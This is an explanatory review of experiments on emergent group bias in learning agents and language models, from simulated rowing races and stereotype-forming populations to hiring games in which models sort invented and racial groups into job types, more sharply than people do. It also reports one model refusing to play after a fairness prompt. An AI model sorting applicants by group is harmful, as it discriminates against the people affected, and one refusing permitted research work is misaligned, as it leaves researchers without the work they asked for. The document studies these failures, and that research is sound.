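Six players crossed a river two or eight times in boats that each needed two rowers. A player could paddle or flail. When both rowers paddled, the boat moved one cell every three time steps. When either flailed, the boat had only a 10% chance of moving, and a partner who was paddling lost half a point. The race therefore has the structure of a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. In the simplified version the researchers analysed mathematically, two cooperators earn 3 points each, a lone cooperator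 earns nothing and anyone who defects earns 1. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so the difficulty is finding a partner who will cooperate.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing a partner. The table gives the total payoffs when a partner picked by colour has a 50% chance of cooperating.

| How the player chooses | 2 races | 8 races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By colour every time, whatever the partner does | 3.0 | 12.0 |
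| By colour, but keeps any partner who cooperates | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| By colour once, then by watching how everyone rows | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| With full knowledge from the start | 6.0 | 24.0 |

An agent that watches others instead of relying on colour gains 3(k − 1)(1 − ρ) points (the third row's formula minus the first's), where k is the number of races and ρ is the chance that a partner picked by colour cooperates. Over eight races, the gain is 10.5 points if ρ is 50%, 2.1 points if it is 90% and zero if colour is a perfect guide. An agent that trains where colour is a good guide therefore has little reason to learn to watch, and may lack the skill when it moves to a population where watching would help.

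In the actual race, each learner trained among 20 pretrained players. Ten of these paddled and ten flailed, and ten were purple and ten teal. The researchers had trained them by giving extra reward for one kind of stroke. The number of purple paddlers varied from none to all ten. When there were five, colour did not predict how a player rowed. Each learner then played 50 test episodes with unfamiliar players whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

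The researchers counted how often a learner shared a boat with purple cooperators, purple defectors, teal cooperators and teal defectors. Their discrimination index adds up the differences between colours and subtracts the differences between kinds of behaviour. If a learner shared 20 boats with purple cooperators, 20 with purple defectors and five with each kind of teal player, the colour differences would be 15 and 15, the behaviour differences would both be zero, and the index would be 30. A learner that chose purely by behaviour would score about −30 or lower, and one that chose at random would usually score between −10 and 10.

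| Memory | Races | Index in first race | Index in last race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The agents with memory had a recurrent network, which carries information forward over time. Every player wore a badge, a small pattern of pixels unique to it within the episode. An agent without memory can see a badge but can't connect it with how its wearer rowed in an earlier race, so it can't return to a good partner or avoid a bad one. An agent with memory can make that connection, so it could rely less on colour as the episode went on. Longer episodes also reduced discrimination, as the formula predicts.

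Even so, the agents with memory used little of what they could see. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that they all behaved more like the player in the first row of the payoff table than like any other player in it.

The agents' discrimination rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the link between colour and rowing in training. This was better than the theory had predicted, because a perfect reward maximiser would fully exploit any detectable link, so weakening the link would make no difference until it disappeared. If other learning systems behave in the same way, removing part of the bias from their training experience will remove part of the discrimination.

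### Bias from familiarity alone

Colour had once been a useful guide for the rowing agents, but *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can come to favour their own colour even when colour has never predicted anything. Eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own randomly initialised network, gathered resources and then interacted in pairs. The more closely two agents' collections matched, the more reward they earned. The agents' own colour did not affect any reward.

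The researchers built segregation into the simulation. Agents spent about half of their episodes only with their own colour and the rest in mixed company. The mixed episodes ranged from eight agents of one colour and none of the other to four of each. In the standard condition, with six and two, only about 21% of the other players in an agent's episodes were of the other colour. At intervals, the researchers copied an agent, turned off the copy's learning, and let it choose between one red and one blue partner, neither of which could move.

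Red and blue agents each preferred their own colour. The bias was largest in populations where the two colours never met, and smaller the more they mixed. It also declined with further training wherever there was any contact. An agent that starts from raw pixels has to learn that approaching another agent is rewarded, and it learns this sooner for the colour it meets more often. The preference reflects a difference in how much the agent has learned about each group, and nothing in the reward discourages it.

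Changes to the surroundings support this explanation. When a wall let red and blue agents see each other but not interact, the bias remained very high, so seeing the other group was not enough to remove it. When the researchers divided the area into eight cells and started one red and one blue agent in each of seven cells, the bias disappeared, except in the condition where the colours never shared an episode. Making the two colours similar shades of purple reduced the bias, presumably because what an agent learned about one shade carried over to the other.

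Köster and colleagues then gave each group one undesirable member. Interacting with it froze both agents for longer than usual, and only a single pixel distinguished each agent from the others in its group. Agents learned to avoid the undesirable member of either group when the delay was very long, and avoided neither when it was very short. At intermediate delays, they recognised the undesirable member of their own group more reliably than that of the other group. Populations with a larger gap in recognition also had a larger group bias, with a correlation of 0.63 across 13 runs. The correlation doesn't establish which caused the other, but the researchers plausibly suggest that an agent that can't tell outsiders apart lowers its estimate of all of them because of one undesirable member.

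The bias formed early and faded slowly. It faded only because agents could not permanently avoid the other group and contact remained as rewarding as before. Köster and colleagues call these conditions ideal. A hiring agent that chooses whom to try lacks them, so its bias can persist, as Bai and colleagues' experiments with choosers show. Other agents can also limit an agent's experience. When Köster and colleagues trained an agent with equal exposure to both colours and then placed it among biased agents, it interacted more with its own colour because the others favoured theirs.

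In the rowing experiment, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested how their agents behaved among new players, but not whether further training would have led to a similar recovery. An agent whose network stays fixed after release is in the same position as the rowing agents were during the test. It can adapt within an episode if it has a memory, but it keeps the habits it learned in training.

### Stereotypes that outlast their cause

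A population may keep a bias even after every member who formed it has left. To study this, Gelpí and colleagues simulated workers who could chop wood, mine stone or build houses. A skilled miner succeeded in 75% of attempts to mine and 25% of attempts to chop, and the reverse was true for a skilled chopper. To earn a point, a worker had to sell two units of wood or stone to a buyer, itself a learning agent. The buyer saw a 16-digit code identifying the worker and had to guess correctly which material was on offer, or there was no sale.

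When the workers' codes were unrelated to their skills, the buyer learned to treat workers as individuals and guessed their skills correctly 95% of the time, although learning took longer in larger populations. The researchers then turned three of the digits into a group label. Half of each group now shared one skill, and a quarter had each of the others, so a group whose most common skill was chopping had two choppers for every miner. The buyer could still have learned every individual's skill, but the group pattern was quicker to learn. In the smallest population, it usually guessed correctly for a miner in a chopping group. In a population of 600, it almost always guessed that such a miner was a chopper.

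The miners adjusted to the buyer's guesses. On a rough count that ignores houses, if the buyer guesses wood half the time, a miner needs about 2.7 turns to collect two units of stone and two attempts to sell them, or 4.7 turns per point. Wood would take ten turns. If the buyer guesses wood 90% of the time, stone takes 12.7 turns per point and wood only 9.1, so the miner earns points faster by chopping wood, even though it is bad at it. By this count, switching to wood is faster once the buyer guesses wood about 85% of the time. Each miner who switches gives the buyer more evidence that this group sells wood.

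Across the simulations, workers whose skill was less common in their group collected the material they were good at less often than comparable workers in the unlabelled population, by about 21 percentage points. They also earned less, while workers with their group's more common skill earned slightly more. Average earnings for the whole population barely changed.

Gelpí and colleagues next replaced the workers, a fifth at a time, with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their group. The stereotype grew stronger. Each batch of newcomers met a buyer that expected the old pattern, and they learned to conform to it. After replacing all the workers, the researchers replaced the buyer with an untrained one, which learned the same stereotype from the workers' behaviour. By then, the groups did not differ in skill, and collective earnings had fallen well below their earlier level.

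The researchers built in both the original link between label and skill and the gradual replacement of the population. If they had replaced everyone at once, there would have been no habits to pass on, and the population would have been back where the unlabelled one began. In Coate and Loury's model, workers end up with different skills because employers expect them to. In this simulation, skills are equal and only behaviour differs, but a new buyer sees only the behaviour.

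People playing the same game behaved similarly to the simulated agents. In the experiment, 447 participants played either a worker or the buyer, facing behaviour recorded from one of the simulations. Workers whom the buyer misjudged came to sell more of the material they were bad at collecting. After the simulated population had been completely replaced, participants playing the buyer overestimated by 19 percentage points the share of a group's members who had its typical skill. Of these participants, 41% called the simulated world fair and 13% unfair. Their measured support for social hierarchy and for the existing order made no meaningful difference to how much they stereotyped.

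### A population that learns whom to trust

The reinforcement learners in the last three simulations could not tell one another what they thought, but language-model agents can. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models a population that learns from such messages. In its main simulations, 100 agents discuss five yes-or-no issues. Each issue is a list of 30 numbers, x, much like a language model's internal representation of a question. Each agent has its own list of 30 weights, w, and answers yes if the weighted sum w·x is positive. It also keeps a number μ for its distrust of each of the others. At each step, a randomly chosen sender states its opinion on one issue to a randomly chosen receiver.

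The receiver treats the message as a report of the true answer that the sender may have reversed. Let a be the receiver's probability that the stated answer is right, judged before hearing it, and d its probability that this sender reverses the truth. The probability of hearing this particular message is then

Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d.

Z is low when a trusted agent states something the receiver thinks false, or a distrusted agent states something it thinks true. The receiver then changes its opinion and its distrust in the directions that would have made the message less surprising:

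opinion change ∝ (1 − 2d) g(h) / Z

distrust change ∝ (1 − 2a) g(m) / Z

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and g is the bell-shaped density of the normal distribution. The quantity h, which measures agreement, is positive when the receiver agrees with the message and grows with its confidence. The share of a standard normal distribution below h is a. The quantity m measures distrust and determines d just as h determines a. Agents also track their own uncertainty and update less as they become more certain.

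The opinion change is positive, meaning the receiver moves towards the message, when d is below one half. An agent therefore learns from those it trusts and moves away from those it distrusts. Distrust falls when a is above one half, so agreement builds trust. When a message is surprising, the receiver's opinion and its distrust of the sender can both change, and the one it holds less firmly changes more. Suppose the receiver is 84% sure that the message is wrong (h = −1) but only mildly trusts the sender (m = −0.5, so d is 31%). The two expressions come to 0.25 for opinion and 0.65 for distrust, so the receiver mostly concludes that the sender is unreliable and only slightly reconsiders its own view.

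The population divides even before group labels play any part. Caticha and colleagues ran eight simulations of 400 agents with random initial opinions and random trust. By the end, the agents had split into two camps with opposite opinions, and they trusted members of their own camp and distrusted members of the other. When two agents agree by chance, trust rises, which makes the next message more persuasive and leads to more agreement. Disagreement reinforces itself in the same way.

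Caticha and colleagues conclude from this that agents who each learn well can still do badly as a group. Their rule is the best one for a single student learning from a single, imperfectly reliable teacher, but the population polarises when every agent uses it on every other. They add that pure Hebbian learning, a cruder method that adjusts the weights towards each message without estimating the sender's reliability, does not lead to discrimination.

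The rule is arguably no longer optimal here, because it assumes that a true answer lies behind each message. The simulated agents hear only one another's opinions, which partly reflect what they said earlier. With no outside check, they can judge reliability only by agreement, so they wrongly treat agreement as accuracy. Caticha and colleagues themselves write that optimality depends on the context in which agents operate. Yet a developer who tested the rule on one student and one teacher would find nothing wrong with it. If the agents regularly learned the right answers, the population might not split. In the boat race, where a good partner brought an outside reward, better use of information reduced discrimination.

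### What a group bias does to the population

Caticha and colleagues then give each agent one of two arbitrary labels, A or B. Some agents ignore the labels, and the rest are biased. When a biased agent receives a message, it adds a number b to h if the sender shares its label and subtracts b if the sender does not. If b is 0.5, a message the receiver was undecided about counts as 69% likely to be right when it comes from the receiver's own group and 31% likely when it comes from the other. If b is 1, mild agreement with an outsider counts as disagreement, so the receiver trusts the outsider less for saying something the receiver already believed. A negative b favours the other group.

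The researchers varied b and the share of biased agents over a grid of 90,000 combinations and ran each combination twice, with about five million messages per run. To describe the outcomes, they borrowed the idea of an order parameter from statistical physics: a single number that shows how a large collection of parts has organised itself. For each pair of agents, let ρ be the similarity of their opinions, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Let η be their average trust in each other, from −1 to 1, and let G be 1 if they share a label and −1 if they don't. The three order parameters are averages over all pairs:

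- opinion–trust alignment, the average of ρη, is high when agents trust those they agree with;
- trust–label alignment, the average of ηG, is high when agents trust their own group and distrust the other;
- label–opinion alignment, the average of Gρ, is high when opinions divide along group lines.

Four collective states appeared.

| State | Where it appears | Opinion–trust | Trust–label | Label–opinion |
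| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarisation without discrimination | b near zero, or few biased agents | positive | near zero | near zero |
| Discrimination with opinion alignment | b positive, bias common enough | positive | positive | positive |
| Discrimination without opinion alignment | b positive, more agents ignore labels | positive | positive | near zero |
| Frustrated out-group favouritism | b negative, bias common enough | near zero | negative | near zero |

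In the state of discrimination with opinion alignment, the population splits into two camps, as it would have anyway, and the split follows the label. The groups then actually disagree, so a member of one could cite the other's opinions as a reason for distrust, although the label originally had nothing to do with any issue.

When more agents ignore labels, each opinion camp includes members of both groups. Biased agents still use labels to decide whom to trust, but the groups' opinions don't differ systematically. Caticha and colleagues checked whether this was only a stage before full alignment. With b at 1 and half of the agents biased, label–opinion alignment was 0.033 after 500 messages in each direction between every pair, and 0.034 after a million. With b at 0.5 and every agent biased, it reached 0.597. Comparing the two groups' opinions would therefore not reveal the discrimination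 in the first population.

Physicists call a system "frustrated" when it cannot satisfy all its relations at once. If three members of one group all distrust one another, each tries to disagree with the other two, but on a yes-or-no question at least two must agree, so opinions never settle into camps.

The same four states appeared when the agents discussed 100 issues instead of five, but the boundaries between the states moved, and discrimination with opinion alignment took up most of the region where b is positive. With five issues, the agents can adjust only part of the opinion encoded in their 30 weights, which limits how closely they can align.

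Caticha and colleagues set the bias b by hand, so their model shows how bias in individual agents organises a population but not where that bias comes from. It could come from familiarity, as in Köster and colleagues' simulation, or from the in-group bias that researchers have found in language models.

The bias in the main simulations is also symmetrical, with each group favouring itself. In many real cases, everyone disfavours the same group, sometimes including its own members. The general version of the model has a separate term for this, which depends only on the sender's label, but Caticha and colleagues' additional maps cover other terms. Trust–label alignment would not reveal this kind of bias. Suppose the groups are equally large, and all agents fully trust A and fully distrust B. Pairs within A contribute 1, pairs within B contribute −1, and mixed pairs contribute zero because their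 two trust values cancel. The average is about zero, although every agent discriminates against B. Comparing the average trust each group receives would reveal the bias.

### Checks against a language model

A linear rule with 30 weights is much simpler than a modern AI agent. Caticha and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort, changes its opinions and its trust as their equations predict. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the text it was given.

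For opinions, the model played an analyst of a fictional archive and answered questions such as which of two invented canal locks had opened first. Six records gave it an initial leaning. Another analyst, who had answered between 0 and 20 of 20 earlier questions correctly, then stated a conclusion. The researchers measured the statement's influence by adding records until the model changed its answer, once with the other analyst silent and once after the statement. The difference between the two gave the statement's weight in units of evidence. Across 550 measurements in 11 fictional settings, the statement shifted the model in the predicted direction in 94.7% of cases, and the shift had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the predicted size.

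In the trust measurements, the model first gave its opinion on a mild topic, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. It then read another agent's earlier statements and estimated the chance that this agent's judgement was sound. It estimated this again after reading a new message from the agent that strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's opinion. Across 712 measurements on 20 topics, trust changed in the predicted direction 86.0% of the time, and the correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.85. The researchers fitted one scaling factor in each experiment, which doesn't affect the directions or the correlations.

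This is good evidence that the model's single steps resemble the equations, since it gave more weight to sources it trusted and it trusted sources that agreed with it. But the evidence covers only one model, and about one in seven changes in trust went the wrong way. The prompts contained no group labels, so the experiments did not test b. The model also answered alone, with no other models learning from its replies. Small departures from the equations could cancel out or accumulate over the millions of exchanges in the simulations. Caticha and colleagues name a test on populations of language-model agents as the next step.

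## Experiments in which language models learn from their own hiring decisions

Caticha and colleagues measured how a language model reacts to a single message. A hiring agent makes a series of choices, each of which also determines what it learns next. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models make 40 hiring decisions in a row and compared them with people who played the same game. The strongest models steered four invented groups into different kinds of work, and nearly all of these models did so more sharply than the people. The researchers published the first version in November 2025 and later added agents with tools, real racial labels, groups whose chances of success actually differ, and two settings besides hiring.

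### The hiring game

The game extends the Toma City experiments of Bai and colleagues by adding jobs. The model plays a consultant who helps the mayor fill vacancies. In each round it fills one job, such as doctor or janitor, from four new applicants, one from each of the same invented groups. It immediately finds out whether the person it picked was a good fit, and earns a point if so. All rounds take place in one conversation, so the model can see its earlier choices and their results. As in the original experiments, every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit, but the model isn't told this.

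The 20 jobs fall into four types, based on how warm and how competent people tend to think the workers are. Doctors and teachers are seen as warm and competent, lawyers and bankers as competent but less warm, childcare aides and receptionists as warm but less competent, and janitors and dishwashers as neither warm nor competent. Each type accounts for about ten of the 40 vacancies. In effect the agent runs four searches at once, and it can stop any of them too early. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* gives the example of a model that, after one hire failed as a doctor, avoided that person's whole group for doctors' jobs and made its members janitors instead.

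The instructions may encourage sorting. They present four groups and four lists of jobs, one for each type, and state that jobs may require different kinds of skills. A sensible reader could guess that each group suits one of the lists. Wu and colleagues based these instructions on the ones used with people, so comparing models with people is still reasonable. But a real employer would seldom give its agent instructions in which the groups and job types line up so neatly.

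### Measuring how far groups are sorted

The main measure, the stratification index, is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a group's hires are spread across the four job types. A group's entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the job types, where p is the share of the group's hires that go to each type. It is 2 when the hires are spread evenly and 0 when they all go to one type. The index is 2 minus the groups' average entropy, averaged over repeated games.

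Take a group with ten hires, nine in one type and one in another. Its entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47, so it contributes 1.53 to the index. Other splits give these values:

| Ten hires across the four job types | Entropy | Contribution to the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 7, 2, 1, 0 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
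| 5, 2, 2, 1 | 1.76 | 0.24 |

If every group received ten of the 40 jobs, all four would have a selection rate of 25%, and an auditor who compared only overall selection rates would find no difference between the groups, even in the first row. The auditor would have to compare the rates job by job. The index, in contrast, can miss inequality in the overall rates. If an agent gave all 40 jobs to one group, such as the Tufa, that group's jobs would be spread evenly over the four types, and its contribution to the index would be zero.

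Between-group divergence measures how much the groups differ in their mix of job types. For each pair of groups, it is 0 if both have the same mix and 1 if they have no type in common. Unlike the index, it can distinguish groups concentrated in different job types from groups all concentrated in the same one. Here, however, the four types come up equally often, so the groups can't all be concentrated in the same one. The two measures therefore tend to rise together, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

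The third measure, which Wu and colleagues call the group assignment stochasticity index, makes the same comparison for a single group across separate games. It is high if the Tufa are mostly doctors in one game and mostly janitors in the next. An agent that gave each group a single job type, but chose the types afresh in each game, would average about 0.75, because a group would get the same job type in one pair of games out of four.

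### How the models compared with people

The researchers ran 30 games for each combination of model and prompt style. They tested most models in two styles, answering directly and reasoning step by step before each answer. The human figures come from 200 American online workers. "Frontier" here means the most capable model tested from each developer's family, plus two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

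| Player | Stratification index | Variation between games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Frontier models, average | 1.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, step by step | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 0.48 |

Random assignment scores 0.25 on the index, because ten hires drawn by chance rarely spread evenly. The people scored 0.59 above this and the frontier models 1.14 above it, so the models sorted almost twice as strongly beyond chance. Between-group divergence ranks them in the same order, at 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and 0.69 for the frontier models. Qwen's result can't be distinguished from the human one.

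An agent that picked a favourite group at random for each job type and kept choosing it would score between about 1.3 and 1.7, depending on how the average treats groups with few or no hires. The frontier average is at the lower end of that range, so this repetition is enough to explain it. A score close to 2 requires a different group for each job type, and four favourites picked at random would all differ only 9% of the time. I suspect o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were treating the game as a matching puzzle, with one group for each list of jobs.

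### Learned or inherited

A model might have had preferences before the game began. Even an invented name can sound more like a doctor's than a janitor's, and the order in which the groups appear might matter too. Such preferences would put the same group in the same jobs game after game, so variation between games would be low. For most models it was between 0.45 and 0.61, so the roles changed a good deal, which fits a pattern that starts with chance in the first few hires.

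Wu and colleagues also ran the game with real groups, replacing the invented names with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, and the jobs with ones stereotypically associated with those groups. GPT-4o, answering directly, reached 1.52 on the stratification index, but its variation between games was only 0.14, compared with 0.56 for the invented groups. Across GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the highest variation with real labels was 0.30. With these labels, the models mostly reproduced existing stereotypes. If many employers used separate copies of one model, the sorting of unfamiliar groups would roughly cancel out across employers, but the sorting by race would accumulate.

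The result for one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4, doesn't fit the learning account so well. When it answered directly, its sorting was nearly complete, but its variation was 0.30, no higher than in the test with real races. Another of Wu and colleagues' tests also fits that account less well. They gave the models single vacancies with no history, 400 for each model and prompt style, and calculated the stratification index over all 400 decisions. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. The researchers, however, concluded that the models had started without associations, because all the scores were below the 0.25 for random assignment.

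But that 0.25 applies to games of 40 decisions. Over 400, random assignment would score only about 0.02, because chance evens out. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when answering directly and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.19, so both probably had some preferences before the first hire. When Claude reasoned step by step, its starting score fell to 0.08 and its variation between games rose to 0.61, which looks much more like learning.

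### Changing the model or the task

One way to try to reduce sorting is to raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. Wu and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for four models that answered directly, and sorting fell significantly only in Qwen, to 0.91. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one group, a higher temperature seldom changes which group it names. Higher temperatures also damage longer answers. At 1.2 and above, models that reasoned step by step were producing gibberish after seven to ten rounds. At the normal temperature, step-by-step reasoning reduced sorting in most frontier models, though often by too little to rule out chance.

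The effect also appeared without the game's points and outside hiring. The researchers asked models to settle refugees in Canadian cities and to assign conscripts to military camps, with no points and only the instruction to maximise successful placements. The index averaged 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts. However, both settings kept the four-by-four layout, with four peoples and four regions for the refugees, and four clans and four branches for the conscripts. In the hiring game, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sorted strongly, scoring 1.11 and 1.42, when the researchers ran them as agents that alternated between reasoning and using a tool to make each appointment.

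Lowering the success rate had a larger effect, as the theory of early stopping predicts. When only 10% of hires succeeded, most models sorted less. GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step sorted less than random assignment would. Llama 4 Maverick's sorting was 0.31 with reasoning but still 1.23 without it. An employer can't make its applicants fail more often, so Wu and colleagues also tried more realistic rates. They asked GPT-4o what share of the population could succeed in each job and used its answers, which ranged from 6% to 87%. Sorting went back up to 0.82 for direct answers and 0.60 with reasoning.

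Giving the models more information about the applicants also lowered the index. In the refugee setting, adding each person's age lowered it by 0.43 on average, education by 0.59, and both together by 0.70. Hair colour and tattoo shape together lowered it by 0.42. Most models came close to random assignment when given both age and education, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

This improvement may not mean that the models discriminate less, because they may have found something else to sort by, such as age or education. The researchers drew both at random and describe no effect of either on success. An agent that sent young people to one region and old people to another would do well on an index of ethnic stratification, yet age is also a protected attribute in many settings. One would have to calculate the index for every attribute in the file to see whether extra information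 reduces discrimination or shifts it to another attribute.

In all of these variations, the models learned immediately whether a hire had worked out. A company may need a year to find out, and its agent could make hundreds of hires before the first result arrived. Slow feedback would delay the learning that Wu and colleagues observed, but an agent could still draw hasty conclusions once a few results came in.

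### Appeals to fairness and a bonus for variety

Wu and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to try to be fair. In another, they described it as an assistant whose values include equality and fairness, and in a third, they described Toma City as a place with a shared norm of valuing diversity. These helped some models but not reliably, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after the description of its values. In the fourth, they told the model that the mayor would pay extra for variety. With this offer, every model except Gemini sorted less than random assignment would and less than people who received the same offer.

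The bonus for each hire was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that type of job. Over ten vacancies of one type, an agent that always hires from one group earns a bonus of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9 points, while an agent that rotates among the four groups earns about 6.7. Over the whole game, the agent that rotates earns 15 more bonus points than the other, and both can expect 36 points from successful hires.

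It isn't surprising, then, that the bonus worked better than asking for fairness. "Try to be fair" doesn't specify what fairness requires, so a model might treat hiring from the group with the best record as fair. The bonus specifies what to do, and the model can calculate its value before every choice. Wu and colleagues describe the intervention as an incentive to explore, but I think it is closer to an instruction to rotate among groups. Exploration is no longer needed once an agent has learned how each group performs, but the bonus continues to reward variety.

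This is also why the bonus can lower the success rate, as the researchers found in a version where each group really was suited to one type of job. Suppose the best group for a job succeeds 90% of the time and another group 10% of the time. After five hires from the best group, a sixth is worth 0.9 + 1/6 = 1.07 points on average with the bonus. A first hire from the other group is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.10, so an agent that maximises its points will choose someone who will probably fail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an employer would need to know whether the groups differ before it could tell whether the bonus was appropriate, but this is what the agent was supposed to learn.

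If the groups were races or sexes, an employer would also have a legal problem. To earn the bonus, the agent has to consider each applicant's group in every decision, and rejecting someone because of their group is direct discrimination in the legal sense.

### Whether the models were making a mistake

In the main game, sorting doesn't reduce the expected number of good hires, which is 36 out of 40 for both the greediest player and the most careful explorer. The models don't have this information, but a player who has just seen several successes in a row has little to gain from trying someone else. The main result therefore doesn't prove that language models reason badly about evidence.

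A better test of their reasoning is a game in which exploration can improve results. Wu and colleagues ran one with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each type of job, one group succeeded 90% of the time and the others 85%, 80% and 75%, and the best group differed from job to job. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked which group was most likely to succeed in each type of job. The models named the right group 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They named the worst group 23.3% of the time. When the researchers doubled the game to 80 rounds and told the models so in advance, the share of right answers was 26.2%.

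The game was very hard, which partly explains why the models appeared to learn nothing. Forty rounds give about ten hires for each job type, or two or three per group, and rates of 90% and 85% are almost impossible to distinguish on so little evidence. An agent that tried every group equally often and then named the one with the best record, guessing in case of a tie, would be right only about a third of the time, or about 39% of the time in the longer game. The models fell short of both figures, and the second shortfall is clear evidence that they made poor use of the extra rounds. The stakes were small, however, since an employer who chose groups at random would make three fewer good hires in 40 than one who always chose the best group.

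### Whether stronger models sort more

Wu and colleagues found significantly more sorting in newer and larger models within each of the six model families they compared. Some comparisons were mainly between sizes, such as Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or Llama 3.2 with 3, 11 and 90 billion. The comparison of three Gemini Flash versions, from 1.5 to 2.5, was between generations. The trend appears in both kinds of comparison, so it is unlikely to come from one unusual model.

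It also runs against the results of BBQ, an older kind of test that uses separate questions to check whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Newer and larger models generally do better on BBQ, but Wu and colleagues found that the models with the best BBQ results tended to sort the groups most. A model can learn not to express a stereotype in a single answer and still build one up over 40 decisions. A company that chose its agent by such a benchmark could end up with one of the models most prone to sorting.

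The researchers suggest that better models draw more precise inferences from past results. If so, weaker models' low scores don't mean they were fairer in any useful sense. When both answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku, which puts Haiku at about 0.22 or less. That is no more sorting than random assignment produces, and a model that ignored past results would score the same. Such a model would treat the groups equally here, but it would also fail to notice a group that really was better at a job.

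The scores above only cover models released up to 2025. Tech Brew reported in July 2026 that the newest models the researchers tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that newer models again sorted more than their predecessors, but it gave no scores for these three. Developers have since released stronger models, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in them. A sufficiently capable model might recognise the game, or realise that a few successes are weak evidence about a group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no sign of doing either when they failed in the 80-round game, but both models are now old. No independent team has published a replication yet.

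### Stereotypes in a simulated workplace

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, studied agents that watch one another work and talk about it, unlike Wu and colleagues' models, which worked alone. The agents were copies of one language model, had identical prompts and were identified only by number. In each episode, every agent received a random task, such as data science or truck driving, and had an 80% chance of success whatever the task. All the agents learned the results and then talked in pairs, in small groups or in public. In some experiments, a boss agent later took over assigning tasks, using the full record. At the end of each phase, the agents described which work suited each of their colleagues.

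Within a single experiment, some numbered agents were linked to particular jobs almost as strongly as possible, but these links averaged out across all the experiments. When Guo and Xu replaced the numbers with descriptions of age, sex and appearance, the links no longer averaged out. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist, although his description mentioned no qualifications. As in the hiring game, the patterns changed from run to run when the identities were arbitrary, but realistic identities brought out associations the models already had.

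The numbered agents belonged to no groups, though, so they developed only individual reputations. Concluding that person 3 suits data science after two successes is hasty, but it becomes discrimination between groups only if the models extend that conclusion to others who share a label. Guo and Xu's experiment couldn't test whether they would.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge. One of the four indices multiplies the share of an agent's score that falls in its top job category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. With four categories, it ranges from 0.35 for an even split to 1.39 for complete specialisation. It averaged about 0.7 under random assignment and 0.9 under a boss. But an agent that has done five random tasks will, on average, have half of them in its most common category, which already gives 0.69. Colleagues who merely described what they had seen could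 therefore produce a score like the one under random assignment without any stereotyping. The study includes neither this baseline nor a human one.

The increase under a boss is more interesting, because a boss can keep assigning agents tasks based on their reputations. An agent that did well at its first cleaning task may get more cleaning, and then it has no chance to succeed at anything else. Agreement among the agents also rose, from 0.3–0.5 on Guo and Xu's index to 0.6–0.8. But the boss always arrived after a phase of random assignment, so the agents' longer history by then may explain some of the increase.

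Guo and Xu also had a language model read the logs and decide whether stereotypes were present. It found them in 98% to 100% of cases for every family of models, with or without a boss. Because these rates are all so close to 100%, they can't show that a boss makes stereotyping worse. Guo and Xu also don't report testing the model on logs from stereotype-free agents to check whether it would ever find no stereotypes.

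## Experiments with group labels among language-model agents

Unlike Guo and Xu, other researchers have given language-model agents group labels, usually meaningless ones, to see whether agents that share a label treat one another better. Most of the models they tested do, but some of the newest don't, and the results depend a good deal on how much an agent gives up by doing a favour.

These experiments borrow a method from the social psychologist Henri Tajfel. Around 1970, Tajfel and colleagues told British schoolboys that they had been sorted into two groups on trivial grounds, such as preferring Klee's paintings to Kandinsky's, but in fact assigned them at random. Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and their groups. No boy could give money to himself, yet most favoured their own group, and some gave it less than they could have in order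 to leave the other group further behind. Psychologists call this design the minimal group paradigm because group membership is reduced to a label.

### Dividing points between strangers

Wang and colleagues followed Tajfel's method closely. Their agents chose one of 13 columns in a table, and each column set the payoffs for two recipients. Columns nearer one end gave the first recipient more and the second less, while the middle columns treated them about equally. The recipients were either both from the agent's own group, both from the other group, or one from each. Choices between two members of the same group provided a baseline, since the label gave no reason to prefer either.

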